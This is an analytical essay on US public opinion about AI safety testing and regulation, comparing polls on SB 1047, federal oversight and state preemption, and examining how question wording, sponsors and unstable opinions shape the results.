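Fathom's respondents trusted technology companies more than federal agencies, but when other pollsters ask people to choose between government and companies, about seven in ten of those who choose one pick the government. Differences between the samples may again explain part of this discrepancy. In early 2026, 40% of Fathom's respondents were excited about AI and 23% were concerned. In AIPI's survey four months later, 18% were excited and 56% were concerned. The questions differed, but a gap that wide suggests that the two pollsters were reaching rather different people.

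The results also differ because the questions are about different things. Someone asked who can ensure that AI has good guardrails may think of the engineers who have to build them. Someone asked who should have the final say is thinking about power, and the companies' motives then count against them. In Verasight's survey, 43% of adults thought that the regulations AI companies had proposed were designed mainly to benefit the companies, by favouring established firms and blocking competitors. Only 9% thought they were meant mainly to protect the public, and 15% saw both motives equally. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 76% also said that companies were not transparent enough about how they used AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

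### Wanting tests from a government one distrusts

Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of earlier research, found broad support for regulating AI in the United States and Britain, but also a belief that neither companies nor governments could regulate it effectively alone. These views can seem confused, and opponents of a testing mandate might argue that people who distrust the government should not give it more power.

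But people can support a legal duty to test without believing that officials are good at testing, because Congress could require companies to have their models examined by people outside the federal government. The complaints that Fathom heard in its focus groups were largely practical. A Democrat in California said that legislators weren't AI experts and needed to educate themselves first, and an independent in Ohio found the federal government very slow. Such complaints are reasons to have someone else do the testing rather than to drop the requirement.

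Voters who have little confidence in federal agencies may also reasonably prefer them to do the testing, because they have even less confidence in a company's judgement of its own product when billions of dollars depend on the release.

Verasight's survey suggests that many people support giving the government power to block risky AI systems without having decided whether they trust its judgement. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, 30% of adults chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation. In the same survey, 81% supported letting the government block AI systems found to pose a risk. Because the same respondents answered both questions, at least 51% of adults (81 − 30) supported the blocking power without saying that they trusted the government's judgement in this case. Most of them must have been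 undecided, since only 14% of adults chose Anthropic.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that people who trusted government more were more likely to favour regulating AI, by slowing its development or banning some systems, while people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to.

That finding is consistent with high support among people who distrust the government. In a hypothetical case, the 42% of the public who trust federal agencies support a testing law at a rate of 90%, and everyone else supports it at a rate of 70%. Both support rates are invented. Total support would be 0.42 × 90 + 0.58 × 70, or about 78%. Trust would influence opinion, but a large majority of the distrustful would still be in favour. A correlation between trust and support is therefore weak evidence of the level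 of support.

Sargent and colleagues found that stronger support for AI oversight went with weaker support for having private firms run it. Their respondents rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems from 0 to 10, and 48% gave it a 10. With each extra point, the estimated odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by 23%, while the odds rose by 12% for the US government and fell by 9% for private firms. These effects compound, so compared with an otherwise similar person who rated monitoring at 5, someone who rated it at 10 had about 2.8 times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership, about 1.7 times the odds of choosing the government and about 0.6 times the odds of choosing a private firm.

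### Auditors whom the government licenses

Fathom has tested one arrangement that falls between a federal laboratory and an auditor hired by the company. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety standards and licenses private expert bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), which compete to verify AI systems. Companies choose whether to take part. According to Fathom, one benefit of passing is that a court would presume the product complied with the standard unless the other side could show that it didn't.

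In Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)*, 67% of Americans had a positive impression of this framework of licensed private verifiers and 17% had a negative one. That is a good result for an unfamiliar idea, but respondents judged the proposal on its own. Someone with a positive impression of it might like a federal laboratory just as much or more.

The framework's verifiers are also less independent than its name suggests. If they compete for companies' business, a verifier that fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one. The main protection is government licensing, which works only if officials notice lenient verifiers and are willing to revoke their licences. Companies could also decline to take part, so the framework isn't a testing mandate. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent verification organisations but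 would make their reviews compulsory, so the 67% doesn't measure support for either bill.

None of the surveys described here had people choose among a government laboratory, an auditor paid by the company and an auditor appointed by the state. Gallup's "independent experts" could include both kinds of auditor, and AIPI's forced choices include neither. Support for "independent" testing therefore means, at a minimum, that people want someone other than the developer to test the model. The surveys don't show whether people would accept a tester chosen by the developer.

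A pollster could find this out by adding only a few words to a questionnaire. The poll could describe a required audit to everyone and randomly vary two details: whether the company or a regulator picks the auditor, and whether the company or a public fund pays. With 2,000 respondents, each of the four versions would go to only 500 people, but the pollster could still compare the 1,000 who read that the company picks with the 1,000 who read that the regulator does. The same respondents could then be regrouped by who pays. With a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error on each comparison would be at most about 5.4 points.

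If support fell sharply when the company chose the auditor but barely changed when the company paid for the audit, lawmakers could charge the industry for audits without losing public support, as long as a regulator chose the auditors. The White House accord, under which companies hire their own auditors, would then not meet the public's idea of independence.

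## How question wording and sponsors change the result

Two polls of California voters that finished a week apart in August 2024 found 65% and 28% support for SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions. Groups on both sides were paying for polls. At least seven polls on the bill came out between May and September. The bill's core requirements changed little over that time, but the questions varied widely, so the polls come close to a natural experiment on wording.

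### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer would also have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. From 2026 it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, and the state attorney general could have sued it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out large models regardless of how risky their uses were.

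A balanced poll question would have to include some of the objections to the bill that Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several trade associations predicted that regulating model development instead of harmful uses would hamper innovation. OpenAI added that the federal government should handle national security risks. Many critics also worried about the bill's effect on open models, which anyone can download and adapt.

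### The questions compared

The supporters' polls left out the objections to the bill. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which interviewed 800 likely voters in May. Respondents read that companies would have to test their most powerful systems before release and add "reasonable safeguards" if a test showed that a system could be used, for instance, to shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. Among all respondents, 77% supported the proposal, including 55% who chose "strongly support".

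In September another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, had YouGov ask 1,136 registered voters across the country a question with almost the same wording. The group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) shows 78% in favour, including 54% strongly, and 12% against. Two polling companies had questioned different populations four months apart and got the same result, which suggests that the wording mattered more than who was asked. The second poll is therefore weak confirmation of the first, because any slant in the wording was in both.

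The sponsor's press release, Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), used another figure from the same survey. YouGov asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, with no other option, and 80% said he should sign. In July AIPI had asked Californians much the same question but let them answer "not sure", and 52% wanted Newsom to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% were unsure. Excluding those who were unsure, 79% wanted him to sign, so the two polls could reflect nearly the same opinion despite headline figures of 80% and 52%.

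The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) included arguments from both sides in its own questions on SB 1047. Its July questionnaire appears in the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). AIPI told 1,000 Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken "appropriate precautions". It said supporters worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents expected the bill to harm innovation, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest. It also said opponents accused supporters of "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents sound less reasonable than the companies' actual letters did. In the poll, 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it. AIPI's press release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, highlighted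 the 64% support among tech workers.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled another 1,000 voters on 4–5 August. Its *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reports that 65% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was up 6 points from July, but the margin of error on that change is about 7 points, so the rise could be chance. Opposition rose too, because fewer people were unsure.

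The poll that found 28% support began four days later. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported that the polling firm Bold Decision had surveyed 1,005 likely voters on 9–12 August. The memo does not name a client, but The American Prospect, a magazine, reported that the California Chamber of Commerce was promoting the poll as its own and that a Chamber representative had defended the question. In an article dated the day the interviews began, CalChamber (2024), the Chamber's news service, described a coalition the Chamber was leading against the bill.

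Bold Decision told voters that SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". The pollster also said that small startups might be fined tens of millions of dollars for failing to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that "burdensome regulations" might drive investment and jobs out of California. The description did not mention safety, testing or catastrophic harm. Given this wording, 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral.

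In September the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) tried to settle the matter by writing a question with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. It published the result in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The table compares the main questions, and its last column excludes people who were unsure or neutral.

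| Poll, 2024 | What the bill would do, according to the question | Case for | Case against | For–against | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Make companies test and add reasonable safeguards | Examples of catastrophic harm | None | 77%–not published | – |
| AIPI, July | Require safety tests; create liability for catastrophic harm | Cyberattacks, bioweapons | Lost innovation, red tape, "fear mongering" | 59%–20% | 75% |
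| AIPI, early August | Require safety tests; create liability for catastrophic harm | Cyberattacks, bioweapons | Lost innovation, "fear-mongering" | 65%–25% | 72% |
| Bold Decision, August | Create an agency; fine small startups | None | Companies and jobs leave | 28%–46% | 38% |
| YouGov, September (national) | Make companies test and add reasonable safeguards | Examples of catastrophic harm | None | 78%–12% | 87% |
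| AIPI and Dean Ball, September | Require safety protocols, audits and certification; create a state board | Cyberattacks, bioweapons | Concentrated power, harm to open-source AI | 62%–25% | 71% |

Two of these polls left out the opponents' case, and one left out the supporters' case. In the three that included both, between 71% and 75% of people who took a side were in favour.

The fines on small startups and the missing safety rationale in Bold Decision's text probably lowered support more than the new agency did, though nobody varied these phrases one at a time. A state division to oversee developers was the least popular of eight parts of the bill that AIPI tested in July, but 53% still supported it and only 13% opposed it. The joint poll found 62% support for the bill even though it mentioned a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general.

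The question before it may also have contributed. Rosenblatt first told voters that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, then asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. Eighty percent called it very or somewhat important. Voters then read in the next question that SB 1047 might drive companies away.

The memo also reports "great concern" among voters that laws like SB 1047 would hamper innovation and hurt jobs, but none of the five published questions asked about that concern. Respondents read a claim that the bill would have these effects and then opposed it, and the memo described them as concerned.

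### The charge of push polling

Wiener told The American Prospect that the Chamber asked a "manipulative push poll question" about a "made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist not involved in the bill called the Chamber's question badly biased and said AIPI's was "much fairer".

The American Association for Public Opinion Research defines a push poll as telemarketing disguised as research (AAPOR, 2022). The callers want to persuade as many voters as they can, so they may ring many thousands of people, ask one or two hostile questions and hide who they are. Bold Decision interviewed about a thousand people, asked about more than the bill and put its name on the results, so by AAPOR's definition it was running a survey rather than a push poll.

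Even serious polls sometimes include "push" questions, which contain explosive or even incorrect information, according to the Insights Association, a trade body for researchers. Campaigns use these questions for message testing, to learn which arguments move voters. AAPOR accepts message testing as legitimate research if the pollster treats respondents fairly and tells them nothing false or misleading.

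Bold Decision's question fails that test. The Chamber's representative said that the text came from the bill and highlighted its financial penalties. But the bill covered developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, and few people would call a company like that a small startup. The final version also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting one of these models. A well-funded startup might do that, but the question misled voters who pictured a company of a few people.

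The supporters' polls deserve some of the same criticism. After its first question, David Binder Research gave voters more detail on the bill's main provisions, and support rose from 77% to 82%. This was also a kind of message test, and the firm did not report how support changed when voters heard the objections. The difference is that its description of the bill was broadly accurate, though one-sided.

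Bold Decision's result is still useful as a message test because it indicates how voters might respond if they heard only the opponents' version. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, a co-sponsor of the bill, pointed out to The American Prospect that even this question had not produced majority opposition. Opposition was 46% overall, but 62% among respondents who took a side. A hostile description could evidently reduce support from a large majority to a minority, at least during the survey.

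### What the joint poll settles

AIPI presented the September poll as a response to criticism of earlier research that had found widespread support for the bill. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, calls the poll an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree design together so that neither side can reject the method afterwards. The poll surveyed 1,018 likely California voters on 13–14 September and found majority support among Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%).

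Most voters supported SB 1047 when given a description that one of its informed critics had helped write. The Chamber found more opposition than support, but that result depended on its own wording. The poll is also the only one in the table whose main question mentioned audits, though it did not tell respondents who would conduct them.

It is harder to tell whether AIPI's earlier wording had inflated support. Among people who took a side, support was 75% in July, 72% in early August and 71% with the agreed wording, which suggests that it had not. But in AIPI's late August poll, 70% of all respondents supported the bill. Support was 8 points lower with the agreed wording about two weeks later, and chance alone would plausibly explain a drop of only 5 or 6 points. Events between the two polls could also have contributed, since the legislature had passed the bill and more voters may have heard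 the arguments against it.

Ball accepted the wording, but the Chamber might have rejected it. Ball did not represent the companies that opposed the bill, and he liked parts of it. On a Lawfare podcast, he called transparency about safety plans a good idea for the industry in general.

The joint poll asked two further questions. The first added the opponents' arguments that AI laws should deal with current harms and that long-term risks should be left to the federal government. On that question, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. The second named prominent people and organisations on each side, and the supporters' lead narrowed to 48% against 33%, with 19% unsure. Among respondents who took a side, the share agreeing more with the supporters fell from 71% on the original question to 66% on the first further question and 59% on the second.

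Most of the fall came from Democrats, whose support dropped from 68% to 61% and then to 50%, while Republican support went from 53% to 46% and then 47%. Voters learned that the critics included Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, and London Breed, the Democratic mayor of San Francisco, and that the supporters included Elon Musk. These names are a plausible explanation for the Democratic drop, since Democrats with no firm view of the bill might well have followed Pelosi.

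The poll cannot confirm this, because AIPI and Ball changed the arguments along with the names. The critics now also objected that the bill was vague and would burden startups, a milder form of the Chamber's point. The same respondents also answered all three questions in a row, so some may have changed their minds after hearing repeated objections. By contrast, Bernie Sanders's name moved support by only about 5 points in Verasight's randomised test. To isolate the effect of Pelosi's and Musk's names, the pollsters needed to remove them for half the respondents and change nothing else.

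The 62% is the better estimate of what voters thought of the bill's contents when given a short, balanced description. The 48% was measured under conditions closer to those of a public campaign, where voters learn who is on each side before they learn what a bill contains. Both are well below the 77% to 80% that the bill's sponsors were advertising.

### AIPI's eight framings

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) examined question wording again in its June 2026 national survey. It reports that support for federal oversight "persists across question framings", ranging from 59% to 78% over eight questions. Oversight led by at least five to two on every question.

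These questions described different policies, not one policy in different words, so the 19-point range in their results does not measure how much wording matters. The lowest figure, 59%, was for the government testing that companies already accept voluntarily. The highest, 78%, was for mandatory guardrails when the only alternative was no regulation. Other questions were about a testing bill, a review like the one for new drugs, and who should write the standards. Wording could have raised one figure and lowered another, but readers could not tell from the range.

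Two of the eight questions ask about nearly the same policy: one on a formal safety review, and one that offered a choice between drug-style review and light-touch oversight. Among people who took a side, support was 77% on both, so AIPI's claim holds up, at least for this policy.

The evidence would be stronger if different people had answered the two questions. Someone who has just supported a safety review may choose it again to be consistent. Researchers avoid this with a split sample, in which each respondent sees one randomly chosen version. The AI Policy Institute writes that the range of 59% to 78% came from its "split-sample experiments".

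The toplines, the published list of questions and results, contain no sign that the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) randomised any of the eight oversight questions. Where only some respondents saw a question, AIPI printed how many there were and why, as it did for the 823 voters who said whom they had supported in 2024. None of the oversight questions has such a note, which suggests that all 1,007 respondents answered all eight. AIPI may have randomised some of them without marking it, but readers can't check this from the published files.

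The order of the questions could also have affected the results. In the printed order, the first question on AI policy got 59% support. The guardrails question came 15 places after it, and the question on the testing bill, which got 71%, came 20 places after it. Both followed the statements about losing control of AI.

A split sample would also have been less precise than AIPI's report implies. The survey's margin of error is 4.2 points. Halving the sample multiplies the margin by √2, and comparing two halves multiplies it by √2 again:

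4.2 × √2 × √2 = 8.4 points

Only a difference of more than about 8 points between two wordings would then have been good evidence that the wording mattered. With an experiment of this size, AIPI could miss a real effect of 5 points and conclude that support "persists".

Another way to check a result is to run a new poll on the same ideas in different words, since a finding that holds under both wordings is more reliable. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, did this in April 2023, when it polled 2,444 adults partly to replicate a recent YouGov survey on AI, including a question about regulation like the FDA's.

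### How the alternative changes the answer

AIPI's questions about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, come closer to an experiment than its eight framings do. Two of the questions offered an identically worded ban on new data centres in the respondent's community, but each paired it with a different alternative. The ban drew 57% support against data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38% against data centres with safety, security and job protections. The same people apparently answered both questions, so at least 19% of voters switched away from the ban because the alternative had changed.

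The AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) most quotable result is that 78% preferred mandatory guardrails to an approach in which AI developers would face no additional regulation and only users would be held responsible for illegal acts. AIPI's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports the same contrast from competitive races, where 81% preferred guardrails and 6% to 8% preferred no regulation. The extreme alternative partly explains these figures. When AIPI offered voluntary review, a much more realistic alternative to a mandate, 65% preferred mandatory review.

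AIPI's three highest results, from 82% to 86%, came from questions that offered no alternative or objection. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a statement, such as that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". People tend to agree with such statements, particularly when they have given the subject little thought. One of the three questions also combined two claims, that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. A voter who doubted the first but liked the idea of Congress being careful could not express both views in one answer.

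The report's treatment of Republicans is a plainer case of overstatement. A chart heading announces that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among them, above eight measures that range from 66% to 77%. AIPI's own toplines include others that do not clear it:

| Measure | Republican support |
|---|---|
| Testing for national security risks | 65% |
| Review like the one for new drugs | 64% |
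| Required instead of voluntary review | 62% |
| Safety review instead of "AI opportunity" | 62% |
| Government-led instead of company-led standards | 61% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 49% |

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) also prints the 61% and the 49% in another chart on the previous page. Only three of its eight framings of federal oversight had more than 65% support among Republicans. Each still had the support of a clear majority, so an accurate heading would have supported AIPI's argument nearly as well.

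### Polls on who should make the rules

Industry groups have polled less on testing than on whether states should regulate AI at all. The two subjects are connected because a federal law that overrides state laws (known as preemption) could remove requirements like those in the state bill SB 1047.

In the earlier SB 1047 polls, answers also depended heavily on the question. Rosenblatt asked where AI policies would be "best addressed", and Californians chose the federal level by 51% to 25%. AIPI and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 47% said yes, while 34% wanted only federal regulation. In July, AIPI had asked whether the state should lead or avoid "harsh regulations", which few people want, and leading won by 57% to 16%.

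In November 2025, TechNet, a trade group that represents technology executives and had opposed SB 1047, commissioned a Morning Consult poll of 1,978 registered voters nationwide. TechNet's *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025) reports that 75% wanted a single national policy. TechNet's *76% of Voters Prefer a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025) had reported almost the same result earlier that year.

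Groups that oppose preemption got what looked like the opposite result. On 21 November, the day before TechNet's interviews began, the Institute for Family Studies announced that 57% of voters opposed blocking state AI rules and 19% supported it, according to a copy of the release on RCN America Virginia (2025). Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports a poll from that spring in which 59% opposed a ten-year ban on state regulation and 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI.

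These results conflict less than the headlines do. If 75% of voters want a national policy and 57% oppose blocking the states, at least 32% (75 + 57 − 100) hold both views. Someone who wants Congress to require safety testing everywhere would choose a single national policy in TechNet's poll, but might still want California to act in the meantime. TechNet's 75% is therefore not evidence that voters want fewer requirements.

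TechNet also reports that 68% agreed that state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI, but only 16% of AIPI's respondents in June 2026 said that states should not be allowed to regulate AI. Security standards are narrower than regulation in general, which may explain part of the gap. AIPI also offered a middle option, letting states regulate until Congress acts, and half of its respondents chose it. Some of them might have chosen to bar the states if that option had not been available.

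Sponsors on both sides choose words that favour their position. In a June 2025 TechNet poll, 69% agreed that a "patchwork" of state laws would entrench big developers. A year later, the Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) presented polls from two congressional districts as showing opposition to efforts to "weaken" protection against catastrophic risk. Both words sound bad before anyone has described the laws involved.

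Question order can favour a sponsor too. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports a survey of 2,257 likely voters whose dates overlapped with TechNet's in November. Its first question was whether respondents trusted AI companies to give enough priority to safety, which prompted them to think about the companies' failings before any question about rules. TechNet's first question was whether the country was heading in the right direction, a standard question with no obvious bearing on AI.

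Defenders of the industry have made similar complaints. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes technological innovation, attacks a survey by the Democratic-aligned firm Blue Rose Research (2026). The survey asked people to choose between helping American workers, even if this limited tech companies' profits, and giving the companies incentives, even if they eliminated jobs. ITIF objects that the choice assumes a conflict between workers and companies. It also criticises an advertisement that the firm tested on respondents, which claimed that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure ITIF considers baseless. If ITIF is right, Blue Rose measured how people reacted to something untrue, as the Chamber did with its reference to small startups.

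Respondents are not reliable judges of bias. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies describes a survey for which it tried to write strictly neutral questions, although it openly opposes preemption. Several respondents complained that the survey was biased in favour of the AI industry. They disliked AI so much that they thought a neutral questionnaire left out the obvious points.

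Readers can't tell much about a poll's slant from the company that ran it. Morning Consult ran polls for both TechNet and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. The sponsor's business is also an imperfect guide. Anthropic develops frontier models, yet a Massachusetts poll it paid for found strong support for regulating the largest AI companies.

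## Whether respondents hold settled opinions on testing

One description of SB 1047 drew 65% support and another drew 28%, so many respondents may have had no opinion on the bill until a pollster asked. Answers given without a prior opinion are called non-attitudes, and they are a poor guide for lawmakers because the same person might say the opposite a month later. If support for testing consisted largely of non-attitudes, respondents' answers should change between interviews, many respondents should know little about the subject, and their support should fall when they hear opposing arguments.

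### Guesses and invented laws

The question of whether survey respondents hold settled opinions goes back to political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 essay "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics". Converse used a survey that had asked the same Americans the same questions several times over four years. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Dias (2025), in *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, notes that Converse expected 18 in 20 members of Congress to stay on the same side.

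To explain the pattern, Converse imagined a public made up of two groups. One group has fixed opinions and the other answers at random. If s is the share with fixed opinions, then

share on the same side twice = s + (1 − s) ÷ 2

Since 65% of respondents took the same side when asked again, the model implies that 30% of Americans had a real opinion on the typical question. It fitted a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power almost perfectly, but fitted the others less well.

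Random answers can't explain the results on testing, because they would split about evenly between support and opposition. In the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) June 2026 survey, 71% supported the testing bill and 13% opposed it. If people without an opinion divided equally, they account for at most 13 points of the support, leaving at least 58% of voters who really favoured the bill.

People who are guessing may lean one way. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop asked Americans whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. A third of respondents gave an opinion, although no such act existed, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019). The share fell to about one in ten when interviewers first gave people the option of saying they had no opinion. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, attributed such answers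 largely to the pressure interviewers create through their questions and their handling of "don't know". Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would also give opinions on policies that did not exist.

These rates can be used to estimate a rough worst case. Verasight found 89% support for independent review without offering a "not sure" option. If a third of its respondents had no opinion and all of them said yes, real support would be 56%. AIPI did offer "not sure", so if one in ten of its respondents guessed and all of them chose yes, real support for the testing bill would be 61%. Guessing could be more common than this, because a question that describes a policy gives people more information to base a guess on than just the name of an act. Still, guesses would have to be very common and very one-sided to produce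 the majority.

### Acquiescence

Guesses lean towards yes partly because of acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with a statement whatever its content. Agreeing is polite and takes less effort than looking for objections. In experiments, some people agree with a statement and later with its opposite. The effect averages about 10 percentage points and is larger when the question is difficult or the respondent is tired.

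Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is offered, may have inflated support for AIPI's statements about controlling powerful AI, which 82% to 86% of voters agreed with. Forced choices largely avoid this problem because they don't ask people to agree with a statement. In past comparisons, the share of people expressing a given view was about 14 points lower in a forced choice than when they could simply agree with it. Subtracting 14 points from agreement with AIPI's statements leaves 68% to 72%. AIPI's forced choices between stricter and looser review produced majorities of 62% to 69%, so acquiescence could explain most of the difference, although the questions also covered different policies.

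People answering forced-choice questions on a screen sometimes pick the first acceptable option. In its published questionnaire, the AI Policy Institute listed the weaker policy first in all four of these questions. Unless it shuffled the options, this habit would have reduced measured support for stricter review.

### Answers built from whatever comes to mind

People can give unstable answers even when they aren't guessing. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) looked at Americans who answered the same questions in January and June 1980. Only about half gave the same answer both times on relations with Russia and on the level of government services, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

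Zaller and Feldman argued that most people have reasons for both sides of most issues. When asked a question, people recall a few of these reasons, especially any that the questionnaire or the news has just brought up, and answer from those. In a Cold War experiment they describe, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters work in the United States. Among people who were first asked whether American reporters should be allowed in Russia, the figure was 73%. The earlier question had presumably made them think about fairness.

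A hypothetical example shows how this account differs from Converse's. Suppose everyone in a country has ten thoughts about AI testing, seven in favour and three against, and answers each poll based on whichever comes to mind first. Every poll would find about 70% support, but about 42% of people would give different answers in two polls (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), and a person's first answer wouldn't help predict their second. By Converse's standard, no one in this country has an opinion. The 70% would still be informative, because it would reflect the balance of thoughts in people's minds and would last until that balance changed.

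The public can lean steadily towards testing even if few individuals have a settled opinion on it. If Converse is right, lawmakers should ignore answers from people who are guessing. On Zaller and Feldman's account, those answers deserve some weight, but a campaign or an accident could change them quickly.

### The Annenberg panel

Researchers measure how stable opinions are by interviewing the same people twice and calculating the test-retest correlation. It is 1 if the first answers predict the second perfectly and 0 if they do not predict them at all. In Converse's model, with the public evenly divided, the correlation equals the share of people with fixed opinions, so it would be 0.30 in the example above.

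The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 adults in February–March 2026 and again in June–July. The table compares its results with those for familiar political questions in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019).

| Question | Time between interviews | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Party identification (US) | Years | 0.75–0.85 |
| How often the person uses AI | About four months | 0.66 |
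| AI's expected impact on the country | About four months | 0.64 |
| How much the person has heard about AI | About four months | 0.56 |
| One economic policy question (US, 1976) | Within one year | 0.56 |
| New data centers in the person's area | About four months | 0.55 |
| One economic policy question (US and Britain) | Three to five years | 0.38–0.45 |

Americans' views on AI appear to be about as stable as their views on ordinary economic policy, and much less stable than their party loyalty. The 1976 panel is the fairest comparison because opinions have less time to change over a few months than over several years. The figure for AI's expected impact may slightly overstate stability, since it covers only 1,089 people and apparently leaves out those who were unsure in either interview. The figure for data centers may understate how firm opinions were, because opposition rose from 49%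 to 61% between the interviews and some people had evidently changed their minds.

Some of the instability comes from the questions. The share of adults who said they had heard "a great deal" about AI fell from 27% in the spring to 23% in the summer, although people could hardly have heard less by then. They had probably interpreted "a great deal" differently. The political scientist Christopher Achen made a similar objection to Converse in 1975, arguing that vague questions can make stable opinions look unstable.

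All of this evidence is indirect, because Annenberg didn't ask about testing in either survey. The closest question, asked both times, was whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. Annenberg did not publish the correlation between people's two answers. The share saying "too little" rose from 65% to 68%, but anywhere from 3% to 67% of people could have moved into or out of that group.

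A pollster who repeats a question about testing should publish the share of people who changed their answer as well as the correlation between the two rounds of answers, because lopsided opinion lowers the correlation. When 90% of people give the same answer twice, the correlation is 0.80 if the public is evenly divided but 0.61 if 85% are in favour both times.

### Parties and stable opinions

Opinions on testing may be less stable than opinions on older issues because the parties have given voters less guidance. Freeder and colleagues found that people had stable views mainly when they knew where the parties or candidates stood and agreed with their own side. On sets of four economic questions, the average correlation was 0.82 among people who knew the positions on all four and 0.34 among people who knew none. They estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy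 issues, so dismissing polls on AI testing because opinions are unstable would mean dismissing many other polls too.

The parties' positions on AI are less familiar. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 24% of adults thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about as well as Donald Trump, the largest such share among eight policy areas. If the parties took opposite sides on testing, people's answers might become more stable and more divided.

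A high correlation between people's answers on testing at different times would not necessarily mean that they had thought harder about it. Dias compared policy opinions with basic values, such as compassion for others, in two panels totalling more than 22,000 people. Opinions that matched a party's position usually lasted, even when they conflicted with the person's values. Stable answers on testing could therefore reflect party loyalty. A moderate correlation would not prove that support was shallow, either.

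Nobody has published evidence of settled opinions on AI testing as strong as the evidence on abortion. *Abortion Attitudes Are Coherent, Enduring, and Predict Voter Shifts* (2025) summarises research by Hernandez, Lockhart, Geber and Huber on a panel of 130,000 people. Respondents' reasons for their views on abortion fitted together logically, and those views were more stable than standard measures of personality.

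### What people know about AI and its regulation

In summer 2026, 76% of adults told Annenberg that they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 24% had heard little or nothing. Someone can hear a lot about chatbots and job losses without learning how companies test a model for dangerous abilities, so at most 76% could know much about testing.

Only 1% were unsure whether the government had regulated AI too little, too much or about the right amount, so more than a fifth of adults judged its record despite having heard little or nothing about AI. This is consistent with the experiments with invented laws. People who had not used AI in the past month were also more likely than heavy users to say that the government had done too little (71% to 63%).

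In the AI Policy Institute's survey, between 12% and 20% of voters chose "not sure" on most policy questions. The share barely depended on how obscure the subject was. It was 16% for the testing bill, 17% for a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and 20% for establishing CAISI, the federal testing office, in law. If respondents had relied on what they already knew, far more should have been unsure about CAISI than about safety tests. Most were probably relying on the survey's descriptions.

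People can also support rules without knowing which ones exist. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyses a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, when the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. Whether people had heard of the EU's plans depended mainly on how actively they looked for information, while their support for legal requirements depended much more on their politics and on whether they thought the planned rules were strict enough.

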